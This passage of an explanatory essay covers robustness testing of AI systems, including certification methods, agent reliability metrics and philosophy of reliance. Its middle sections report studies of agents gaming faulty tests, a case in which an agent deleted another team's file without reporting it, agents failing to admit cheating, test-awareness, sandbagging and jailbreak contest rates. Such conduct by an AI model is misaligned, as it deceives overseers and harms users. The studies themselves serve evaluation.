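Researchers have since argued that the line depends largely on the choice of test data. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, cows in the training photographs usually stand on grass and camels on sand, so a model may learn to label any animal on grass as a cow. If the cows in the new photographs also stand on grass, the model will still do well. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) work out the conditions under which a shift exposes such a shortcut, and show that the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading test collections they examined still showed the line, which suggests that these collections don't change the data in ways that make the shortcuts harmful.

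This argument calls for caution, because someone could use it to dismiss any evidence for the line by blaming the test data. Many real changes may also leave the shortcuts in place. Salaudeen and Chiou's team have good grounds for saying that such collections can't show whether a model relies on shortcuts, but how often that reliance does damage depends on where people use the model.

Averages can also hide a loss of accuracy. Suppose model A is right on 90% of the hospital's own images and model B on 95%, and the hospital tests both on 1,000 images from elsewhere.

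| Images from elsewhere | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 of one kind | 540 right (90%) | 510 right (85%) |
| 400 of another kind | 200 right (50%) | 300 right (75%) |
| All 1,000 | 740 right (74%) | 810 right (81%) |

A model that is more accurate on images like its training data can also be more accurate overall on a collection of different images, yet less accurate on a large group within that collection. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in widely used test collections. The paper's method searches for groups of images on which models that did better on familiar data do worse, and some of the groups it found contained more than half of the collection. A search like this will tend to find something, so the existence of such groups is less surprising than their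 size and the recognisable features their images shared.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when training labels are noisy and the data contain many irrelevant features, the relationship can reverse, so that models with higher home accuracy do worse elsewhere. This seems likely to happen with labels that software has extracted from medical reports.

Two papers from January 2026 found that common measures of quality can also stop being useful as models improve or conditions change. *One Model, Many Behaviors* tested how well standard methods could recognise unfamiliar kinds of input using each of 56 image classifiers. Results tended to improve with the classifier's accuracy on familiar data up to about 76%, and to get slightly worse above that. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* tracked a model's perplexity during training. Perplexity rises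 when a model gives the right answer a low probability. On familiar data, lower perplexity was closely associated with better performance. On unfamiliar data, the most accurate version of the model had one of the worst perplexities, so a developer who chose by perplexity would have discarded it.

### Agents that see each other's work

For AI agents, the condition that changes may be the behavior of other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong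 answer it required.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents that saw a teammate's cheating submission labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

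The contrast between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. The teammates in this experiment produced the cheats themselves, so the agents that saw one may have been working on problems where cheating was easier. The instructions for teams also included a sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. A later experiment avoided the first problem by planting a set number of accepted cheats in the record.

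| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still very large, but not universal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. Vaid warns that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

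An accepted cheat might work as permission, or it might show agents how to pass the test. Vaid found evidence for both. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, even though agents saw the same code. The label therefore mattered, but copying remained common. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated.

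The habit carried over to a new problem within the same conversation: 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of the others. It largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents did. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to other work. Still, a company that tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have measured 93% compliance with the rule and had no reason to suspect that the figure depended on an empty record.

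### Agreement by coincidence

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) would say that the company never had good reason to expect that compliance to last. In *Making AI Intelligible*, they imagine a system whose light blinks at photographs of stop signs. We know from its training only that it responds to some property, S, that most of the stop-sign photographs had and most of the others lacked. S may be too complicated for anyone to describe. They argue that a "coincidental convergence" between S and stop signs during training gives no reason to expect the system to be right about new cases, but that an underlying causal structure would give one, even if nobody fully understood it.

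They support this with a point that fits D'Amour and colleagues' experiments. Two systems trained on the same data can classify new cases slightly differently, so they must be responding to different properties. Those properties could differ radically and still nearly coincide across all the cases tested so far.

Their conclusion is too strong as a general claim about new cases. A pollster who samples voters at random can predict an election without knowing why people vote as they do. A held-out test gives the same kind of reason to expect success on further cases from the same source, whatever S is. Their argument works much better for cases from other sources, where random sampling gives no support.

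A model's agreement with the right answers is more than coincidence, in the sense that matters for reliance, if whatever caused it will also operate in the new place. Pneumonia clouds the lung and changes the image, so a model that responds to the cloudiness will tend to be right in any hospital. Agreement can have a cause and still be coincidence in this sense. The space above patients' shoulders matched the right answers because the images came from two collections, but that cause was absent once the Covid-19 model was given images from a single hospital.

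Success in several places is evidence of robustness, because it rules out purely local causes. If a model does well in both Maryland and Spain, its success can't depend entirely on a mark that only Maryland's technicians make. But both places might use portable scanners mainly for their sickest patients. A model could then do well in both by reporting pneumonia more often when it recognises a portable scanner. It would do worse in a hospital that used portable scanners for everyone.

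## Testing whether performance holds when conditions change

Hospital staff can take portable images of patients with clear lungs who would normally go to the fixed scanner, and see whether the model starts to report pneumonia. This test changes one condition on purpose, so the hospital doesn't have to wait for a ward that uses portable scanners for everyone. Collected images only cover the conditions that happened to occur.

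### From a list of changes to a set of results

Testers start by listing the changes they expect in use. For the pneumonia model, these might include the scanner, the patient's position, the exposure setting, the software that compresses the images, and the mix of illnesses on the ward. People who do the work should help with the list, because a nurse will know that oxygen tubes and monitor leads show up on bedside images, while an engineer may not.

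The next step is to vary one item while keeping the others the same, which can show how much that item matters by itself. Suppose 100 patients have an X-ray on both a fixed and a portable machine on the same afternoon, and the model is right on 90 of the fixed images and 70 of the portable ones. The patients are the same, so differences in how ill they are can't explain the 20-point gap. Whether chance could explain it depends on the patients for whom the model was right on only one machine. Suppose it was right on only the fixed image for 22 patients and on only the portable image for 2. If the machine made no difference, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be less than 1 in 10,000.

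A second X-ray exposes the patient to a little more radiation, so the hospital might prefer to use software to blur images from its fixed machine. This is easy to do, and staff can increase the blur in steps until accuracy falls below 90%, the lowest they will accept. But it tests only blur, and portable images may differ in other ways.

Changes can also do more damage together than their separate effects suggest. The hospital's 1,000 test images might divide like this:

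| Scanner and position | Images | Right | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, upright | 860 | 845 | 98% |
| Fixed, lying down | 40 | 37 | 93% |
| Portable, upright | 50 | 43 | 86% |
| Portable, lying down | 50 | 25 | 50% |

Among upright patients, the model's accuracy is about 12 points lower on the portable scanner than on the fixed one. On the fixed scanner, accuracy is about 6 points lower for patients lying down than for upright patients. If the two effects added up, the model would be right on about 80% of portable images of patients lying down, but it is right on only half. Someone who varied one thing at a time from the usual condition would have missed this larger drop.

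Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Six changes that can each be present or absent give 64 combinations, which would need 6,400 images at 100 per combination. Testing only the usual condition, each change alone and each pair reduces this to 22 combinations. The hospital could then add larger combinations that staff know occur, such as a night shift on which a junior technician uses the portable scanner on the sickest patients.

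Testers should report the results for each condition, and for the worst one separately, because the overall 95% hides the 50%. The 50% comes from only 50 images, however, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. The worst of many small groups will also look bad by chance. If a model is right 95% of the time everywhere, and testers divide 1,000 images into 20 groups of 50, there is a better than even chance that at least one group will score 88% or lower. Testers can address this by collecting new images for the worst group and testing the model on them.

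Repeating a test can show how much the outcome depends on chance. If the pneumonia model always gives the same answer to the same image, running it twice on one file is pointless, but the hospital can compare its answers on two images of the same patient taken a minute apart. The hospital should also test the exact version it will use, since retraining can produce a model with the same score but different weaknesses.

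The last step is to test the model on a site, or an AI agent on a family of tasks, that played no part in development. This can reveal dependence on something nobody thought to put on the list. If the supplier uses the results to fix the model, the site or task family has become part of development, and the next version needs to be tested on a new one.

### What a run of successes proves

Suppose the hospital is most worried about severe pneumonia that any radiologist would spot. Staff collect 300 such X-rays, and the model misses none. If its true miss rate were p and the trials were independent, the chance of missing none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 1%. So the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the model misses at most about 1% of such cases.

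"95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above 1%, a run of 300 trials without a failure would have less than a 5% chance of happening. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that also depends on how plausible a low rate was beforehand. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on the rate, so the hospital would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to bring the limit down to 0.1%. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

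The chance of completing a job also falls quickly when the job requires many successes. If runs are again assumed to be independent, an agent with a 95% chance of success on each run has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of succeeding ten times in a row. But if the agent always succeeds on 95% of tasks and always fails on the rest, its chance of completing a randomly chosen task ten times in a row is still 95%. A buyer who plans to give an agent the same task every morning should therefore ask for results from repeated runs of each task.

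### Three hospitals and a fourth

The calculation for 300 trials doesn't carry over to 300 scans from three hospitals if the question is how the model will do in a fourth. Scans from one hospital share its machines, its technicians and its kinds of patient, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians correct for this with the formula

effective number of scans = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total, m is the number per hospital, and ρ measures how alike results from the same hospital are, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for identical. With 100 scans from each hospital and a ρ of only 0.1, the 300 scans are worth about 28 independent ones.

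Counting hospitals instead of scans makes the problem easier to see. Suppose someone picks three hospitals at random from the whole country, and the model does acceptably well in all three. If it did badly in 63% of the country's hospitals, there would still be about a 5% chance of picking three good ones. So the test shows, with 95% confidence, only that the model does badly in no more than about 63% of hospitals. The model would have to do acceptably well in 29 out of 29 randomly chosen hospitals to bring that limit below 10%, and more scans from the first three would not lower it.

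Suppliers also rarely pick hospitals at random. The hospitals that agree to take part in a trial may have newer equipment and more staff than others, in which case even 29 successes would be weak evidence that the system would work in a small rural clinic.

Testing can't fully remove this gap, because any conclusion about untested conditions assumes that they resemble the tested ones in the ways that matter. That assumption is safer for conditions between the tested ones than for conditions beyond them. If accuracy is 94% at a low level of blur and 91% at a high one, it is probably near those figures in between, but these results don't justify assuming that it will hold at twice the highest level tested. The hospital can also use the list of expected changes to compare itself with the three test sites, and run its own test wherever it differs.

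Testers overlook some relevant conditions. Vaid found that agents rarely cheated when they worked alone, but 33% cheated in the first round when they joined a team with an empty shared record and were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Few testers would have thought to vary that statement about what would be accepted.

### Guarantees for a single image

Testing can't cover every possible alteration of an image, so some researchers try to prove that no alteration below a certain size will change a model's answer. Such a proof, called a certificate, is stronger evidence of robustness than a failed attack, which may only mean that the attacker wasn't good enough. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work.

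Their method, randomized smoothing, was the first certified defence to work on full-size ImageNet photographs. It turns an ordinary classifier into a new one in these steps:

1. Make many copies of the image, and add random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the ordinary classifier on a small batch of copies and note the most common answer.
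3. Run it on a much larger batch, and use the share that get this answer to calculate p, a cautious lower estimate of how often the classifier gives it to noisy copies.
4. If p is above 1/2, issue a certificate with radius R. Otherwise abstain.

The radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a percentage into standard deviations. If σ is 0.5 and p is 90%, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64. No change to the image smaller than 0.64 can alter the most common answer. To measure the size of a change, one scales pixel values to run from 0 to 1, squares the change in each pixel, adds up the squares, and takes the square root.

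The proof considers the worst classifier consistent with the vote. An alteration of size d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by that distance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter show that the classifier most vulnerable to this shift has a flat boundary at right angles to it, and that its share of votes for the original answer falls from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

With the same numbers, an alteration of size 0.3 could reduce the share from 90% to 75%, which is still a majority. An alteration of size 0.64 could reduce it to 50%, so the certificate covers only alterations smaller than that. The argument doesn't depend on how the ordinary classifier works, so it applies to networks of any size, including ones that nobody understands.

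The certificate is compatible with the impossibility result for robust behaviour because it doesn't cover every input. Close to a boundary, the vote is nearly even, so the radius shrinks towards zero or the method abstains. A certificate guarantees that the answer is stable but not that it is right, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images on which the answer is both right and certified at a given radius. There is also a small chance, set at 0.1% in the 2019 experiments, that an unlucky draw of noise will produce a wrong certificate.

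Adding copies increases the certified radius only slowly. If σ is 0.5 and every copy gets the same answer, which is the best possible result, a thousand copies support a radius of about 1.2 and a hundred thousand support about 1.9. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds.

For the hospital, the main limitation is that a certificate covers only changes that are small in pixel distance. A change of size 1 could turn one black pixel white, or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255. If a patient leans slightly and every pixel in a 224-by-224-pixel X-ray changes by 10 levels, the size of the change is about 8.8, far beyond any radius mentioned here. Vandenburgh's objection to pixel distance therefore applies to these certificates too.

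### Certification in 2026

In the 2019 experiments, the best smoothed classifiers had a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, and 37% at a radius of 1. Results have since improved, largely because developers now use an image-generating model to clean up each noisy copy before classifying it. Sun, Mao and Vechev compared several versions in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), including their own, which chooses the noise level for each image.

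| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1 | Certified at 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smoothing in 2019, best noise level for each radius | 57–67% | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Newer smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 0% |
| Newer smoothing, σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 24.0% |
| Noise level chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

The zero follows from the radius formula. With 10,000 copies and σ at 0.5, even a unanimous vote supports a radius of only about 1.6. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture, so accuracy falls at smaller radii. Sun and colleagues' method doesn't require choosing one noise level in advance, and it beats the previous leading method of this type at radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. But at each radius in the table, one of the two fixed noise levels does better. Their method suits a buyer who doesn't know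 how large the alterations will be.

Computing time remains a problem. Sun and colleagues needed about 23 seconds to certify each small image on a single graphics card, compared with 14 for standard smoothing. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the repeated sampling with a calculation and certifies nearly ten times faster than the standard method, with higher certified accuracy.

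Another approach uses no noise. Developers build the network so that its output can change at most K times as fast as its input. If a two-way classifier answers "yes" whenever its output is above zero, and the output for some image is 0.8, then with K = 1 no alteration smaller than 0.8 can change the answer to "no". This certificate is certain and needs only one run of the network, but the constraint makes networks less accurate. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled such networks to 2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, they raised certified accuracy from 14.2%, the earlier best for this approach, to 22.4%. Ordinary accuracy was 41.0%, so a buyer would give up much everyday performance for the guarantee.

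So for alterations of size 1, current methods can certify a correct answer for about half of ImageNet's photographs at best.

The leading adversarial tests of language models use people and programs to attack the model. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a public contest, held the month before, in which contestants tried to get past the safeguards of 24 models. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

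Attackers can try again, so their chance of eventually succeeding is higher than the rate per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 59% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts against the strongest model, and a 70% chance in ten attempts against the weakest. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their chances may be higher than this. These figures also come only from the attacks that contestants thought of, and better attacks would raise them.

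### Agents that face repeated runs, new wording and broken tools

Most changes that an AI agent encounters are ordinary events rather than attacks, such as a customer phrasing a request differently, a database returning its columns in another order, or a website being down. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, tested how 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic perform under such changes. The models date from early 2024 to mid-2026, and the newest include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The tests used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent handles airline customers' requests.

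The team defined twelve measures, which fall under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Those closest to the hospital's concerns work as follows.

| What the test varies or checks | Procedure | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | Run each task five times | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks |
| Wording | Use five rewordings of each request | Accuracy with rewordings ÷ original accuracy, at most 1 |
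| Tool faults | Make tools fail with probability 0.2 | Accuracy with faults ÷ original accuracy, at most 1 |
| Data and tool formats | Rename or reorder fields | Accuracy with new formats ÷ original accuracy, at most 1 |
| Confidence | Ask the agent afterwards how confident it is | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |

Most of the models scored close to the maximum when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording requests still hurt the performance of many models, by very different amounts, though the latest models generally did somewhat better. It is odd that an agent can recover from a broken tool but fail because a customer wrote "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". This may be partly because the tested faults were mild, since Rabanser and colleagues say their changes cover only a subset of what agents meet in practice.

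Consistency was low across all the models, even though the team had turned off deliberate randomness in the models that allowed it. Rounding errors and server load can be enough to change what an agent does. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

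Developers can make an inconsistent agent look good by reporting the share of tasks it completes at least once in several tries. The two agents described earlier both succeed 80% of the time, but one always succeeds on the same tasks, while the other succeeds four times in five on every task. Over five tries, the second agent completes nearly 100% of tasks at least once but only 33% every time. The first agent completes 80% by either measure.

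The consistency score is too high when it is based on only five runs. An agent whose success on each run was a coin toss would score 0.2 on average, although its score would approach 0 over many runs. The robustness ratios compare two averages, which can hide changes in individual tasks. If an agent fails 20 out of 100 tasks and then fails a different 20 after rewording, its ratio is a perfect 1, even though 40 outcomes have changed.

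Carvalho and colleagues argue that a robustness measure should respond only to the change in conditions, not to how good the model was beforehand. Dividing by the original accuracy partly achieves this, but it can make a poor agent look better than a good one. An agent whose accuracy falls from 40% to 38% scores 0.95, while one that falls from 90% to 81% scores 0.90, even though most buyers would still want the second.

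The results on confidence matter for anyone who plans to check only the work an agent is unsure about. An agent that always claims to be 80% confident, and succeeds 80% of the time, has accurate confidence on average, but its confidence doesn't help identify the tasks it got wrong. Newer models were better at matching their average confidence to their success rate. They were also generally better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse.

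Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose greatly over 24 months, but their combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability rose only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The score weights its three parts equally, and other weights could give different results. They also used one software set-up per collection of tasks, and models released since mid-2026 may do better. Safety, which they measured separately, improved more clearly, as recent models broke fewer rules. They left it out of the combined score because an average can hide a rare disaster.

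A test can also be faulty. Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. When the team removed these tasks, leaving 26, accuracy rose and the agents' confidence looked more justified, because correct answers given with confidence were no longer marked wrong. For the same reason, the hospital should have radiologists check its own labels, especially on images where the model's answer was marked wrong.

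### Cheating rates across scenarios

Gray Swan's tracker also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
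| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Agents that behave very differently can have the same average cheating rate. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% could come from cheating in 8% of runs in every scenario, or from always cheating in two scenarios and never in the other 23. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could come from cheating in 20% of runs in a single scenario. For a company whose work resembled that scenario, the 20% would be the more relevant figure. Gray Swan also publishes results for each environment, so buyers can look for the one closest to their own use.

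Small differences in the table mean little. Faisal reports an interval from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The interval is wide even though Gray Swan ran each variant of each scenario five times, because extra runs of one scenario add little information about other scenarios, just as extra scans from one hospital add little about other hospitals. This uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

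A model's rank also depends on the kind of change. In another Gray Swan test, attackers hide instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on this test, although they cheated more often than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models.

How a model compares with others on cheating can also depend on who tests it. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran each model 475 times on cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. Forkast reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated before. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was in the middle, though the gap between it and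 GPT-5.4 is small enough to be due to chance.

To count failures dependably, testers also have to examine the record of what an agent did, not just ask it whether it did anything forbidden. AISI found that models did not consistently admit attempted cheating when asked, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time. In some cases the model may have misunderstood the rules, which would also make its answer unreliable.

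### Systems that recognise a test

A language model may detect signs that it is being tested. If those signs make it behave better, being tested is a condition that affects performance, and ordinary tests never vary that condition. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2's outputs expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of the company's other recent models, and said this made the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

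Suppose an agent does nothing harmful in 300 trials but recognises 270 of them as tests. If it might behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test, only the other 30 trials are evidence of how it behaves then. The upper limit on its failure rate in that case is about 10% instead of 1%. Even 10% may be too low, because the 30 scenarios it didn't recognise as tests may be unusual in other ways.

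A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere. It can also be wrong about what the test is for. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a test for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. Forkast reports that in about 70% of the samples where the model tried to work out what the test measured, it was entirely wrong. Its strategies were therefore ineffective, but results from a model acting on a mistaken theory of the test are still a poor guide to how it would otherwise behave.

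Testers can also vary whether a task looks like a test, by running it once with an explicit statement that it is a test and once without. Different results would be a clear warning that performance depends on whether the task looks like a test. Matching results are harder to interpret, since the model may have recognised both versions as tests. Tasks copied from real work are harder to recognise as tests, and monitoring after deployment provides evidence from actual use.

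The pneumonia model presumably cannot recognize a test, but it can still perform differently in one than in ordinary use. If the hospital asks its best technician to take the test images, they will be sharper than the ones the model receives on an ordinary night. The hospital can avoid this by testing the model on routine scans that staff took before they knew about the trial.

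## The case for relying on a system nobody can explain

The hospital can run every one of these tests without knowing how the pneumonia model reaches its answers. Some philosophers think it can also rely on the model without knowing this, as long as the outside evidence is good enough. They mostly agree that explanations can be useful, but they deny that relying on a system nobody can explain is always a mistake.

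### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that careful tests of an AI system's accuracy should count for more than an explanation of how it works. His examples come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain. They have given lithium to people with bipolar disorder for decades, and researchers are still unsure why it works. Doctors had good reason to use both drugs, because patients who took them did better than similar patients who didn't. London also concludes that hospitals should use AI systems that nobody can explain only for tasks they have been tested on.

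London adds that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible explanation can mislead. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats often come before sudden death. The drugs did suppress them. But in a randomised trial of two of these drugs, patients who took a drug died at more than twice the rate of patients who took a placebo.

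The comparison with drugs is imperfect because the model's performance depends more on local conditions. Aspirin contains the same molecule in every hospital and acts on bodies that are much alike, while the pneumonia model's accuracy differs by 30 points between two types of scanner in the same building. Outcome evidence can justify relying on either, but the evidence for the model covers a narrower range of conditions.

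### A randomised trial of breast screening

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports evidence of the kind London wants. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to have their mammograms (breast X-rays) read in one of two ways. In one group, two radiologists read each image without AI, as is usual in Sweden. In the other, an AI system scored each image for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read each of the highest-scoring images, and one read each of the rest.

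| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The two groups were almost the same size, and false alarms were no more common with AI. Interim results had also shown that radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do. Because the women were assigned to groups at random, differences between the women are unlikely to explain the results. Drawing this conclusion did not require knowing how the AI system works internally.

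The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% comes mostly from the 76 additional cancers found at screening. If the number diagnosed between screenings had stayed at 93, the share found at screening would still have risen to about 78%. Some of the additional cancers may have been growing too slowly to cause harm. The fall from 93 to 82 would be clearer evidence of benefit, since cancers that appear between screenings tend to be more dangerous, but it was small enough to be due to chance.

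The trial supports the use of this AI system, with this type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, for women who attend routine screening in Sweden. It doesn't support leaving the AI system to read images alone, because a radiologist still read every one. The clinics relied on the risk score to decide who got a second reader. A country where one radiologist reads each mammogram would need a different comparison, since it has no second reading to save. A hospital that wanted to use the system on patients with symptoms would have to test it on them.

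### Computational reliabilism and its origin in simulation

Few buyers have a trial of 100,000 people to consult. Computational reliabilism is an attempt to set out what other outside evidence can justify belief in a computer's output. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, developed it for computer simulations, such as those that forecast epidemics. A large simulation runs through far too many steps for anyone to check, so if justified belief required checking every step, nobody could justifiably believe its result.

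Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion by adapting process reliabilism. On their account, a researcher is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow an example from Goldman, in which someone who gets a good espresso from a reliable machine is more likely to get another tomorrow than someone who got one by luck from an unreliable machine.

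Ordinary process reliabilism doesn't require people to know that a process is reliable, so it gives little help to a scientist deciding which simulation to believe. Durán and Formanek therefore add a requirement that people have reasons to think the methods of checking a simulation are reliable. Suppose a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated starts by placing residents at random. If the program that generates the random numbers is faulty, the results are worthless, so someone has to check that program, and then perhaps the method of checking it. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this checking ends. In practice, people can stop when no remaining doubt would change their decision, although this doesn't answer a sceptic.

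Durán and Formanek name four sources of reliability. The first is verification and validation. Verification means checking that the program correctly solves the intended equations, and validation means comparing its results with measurements of the real world. The other three are comparing several models, looking at how well the same techniques worked in the past, and consulting experts. Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation stronger than expert opinion, which can be idiosyncratic. They make an exception for fields such as climate science, where data for validation are scarce and more depends on experts.

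By "robustness analysis" they mean building models in different ways and looking for results on which the models agree. This is different from robustness as stability under changed conditions. Their example comes from Marco Ajelli and colleagues, who compared two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the country into cells and modelled travel between them. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the second model's estimate of the number of people affected was 5–10% higher. Agreement between such different models is a reason to think the timing is not a product of either design. However, both simulations started from the same initial conditions, so comparing them could not reveal a mistake in those conditions.

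### The version for machine learning

*Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends the account to machine learning. An output is justified if and only if it was produced by a reliable algorithm, meaning one that produces true outputs most of the time. Durán understands reliability as a propensity, so it depends on how the algorithm would perform over an appropriate range of cases, not only on its record so far. Computational reliabilism therefore makes a modal claim, and its indicators are evidence for that claim.

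Durán contrasts this with justification by transparency, which requires showing how the algorithm's inner workings led to the output. The alternative to transparency resembles how people come to rely on a microscope. They rely on it because its makers used the laws of optics, its users have training, and other scientists can confirm or dispute what the users report.

Durán sorts the indicators into three groups, and regards all three as necessary but none as sufficient. The first, technical performance, includes accuracy, error rates, data quality and tests on data from other sources. The second, scientific practice, covers whether the algorithm uses sound concepts and theories, and whether people with the right expertise helped build it. The third group is social, and includes debate, replication, and acceptance or rejection by the relevant community.

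Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used a system called BenevolentAI to search for existing drugs that might treat the disease, and it identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug. The system was technically and scientifically credible because it combined medical data with accepted knowledge about genes, diseases and drugs. But other scientists warned that baricitinib could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, and the researchers accepted limits on who should take it. In Durán's view, this debate helped justify the output. Large randomised trials later found that the drug reduced deaths among hospital patients, which is stronger evidence than the debate alone.

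A hospital could gather each kind of evidence about its pneumonia model. The results below are invented, except for the accuracy figures from its test.

| Evidence | What staff check | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Whether the software gives the same answers on the hospital's computers as on the supplier's | All 1,000 answers match |
| Validation | The model's answers against known diagnoses | 98% right on fixed scanners, 68% on portable ones |
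| Comparison of models | Whether a model with a different design agrees | Agreement on 97% of fixed images and 72% of portable ones |
| History of use | Error reports from other hospitals | Few errors, but hardly any portable scans |
| Expert knowledge | Whether radiologists think the images show enough detail | Yes for fixed scanners, often not for portable ones |

This evidence supports reliance on the model for fixed images but not for portable ones. Durán similarly allows that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, had a good reputation in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched local doctors' best judgements. The mismatches could reflect doctors' mistakes or different treatment guidelines rather than errors by Watson, but it would be unwise to assume that the American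 results carry over.

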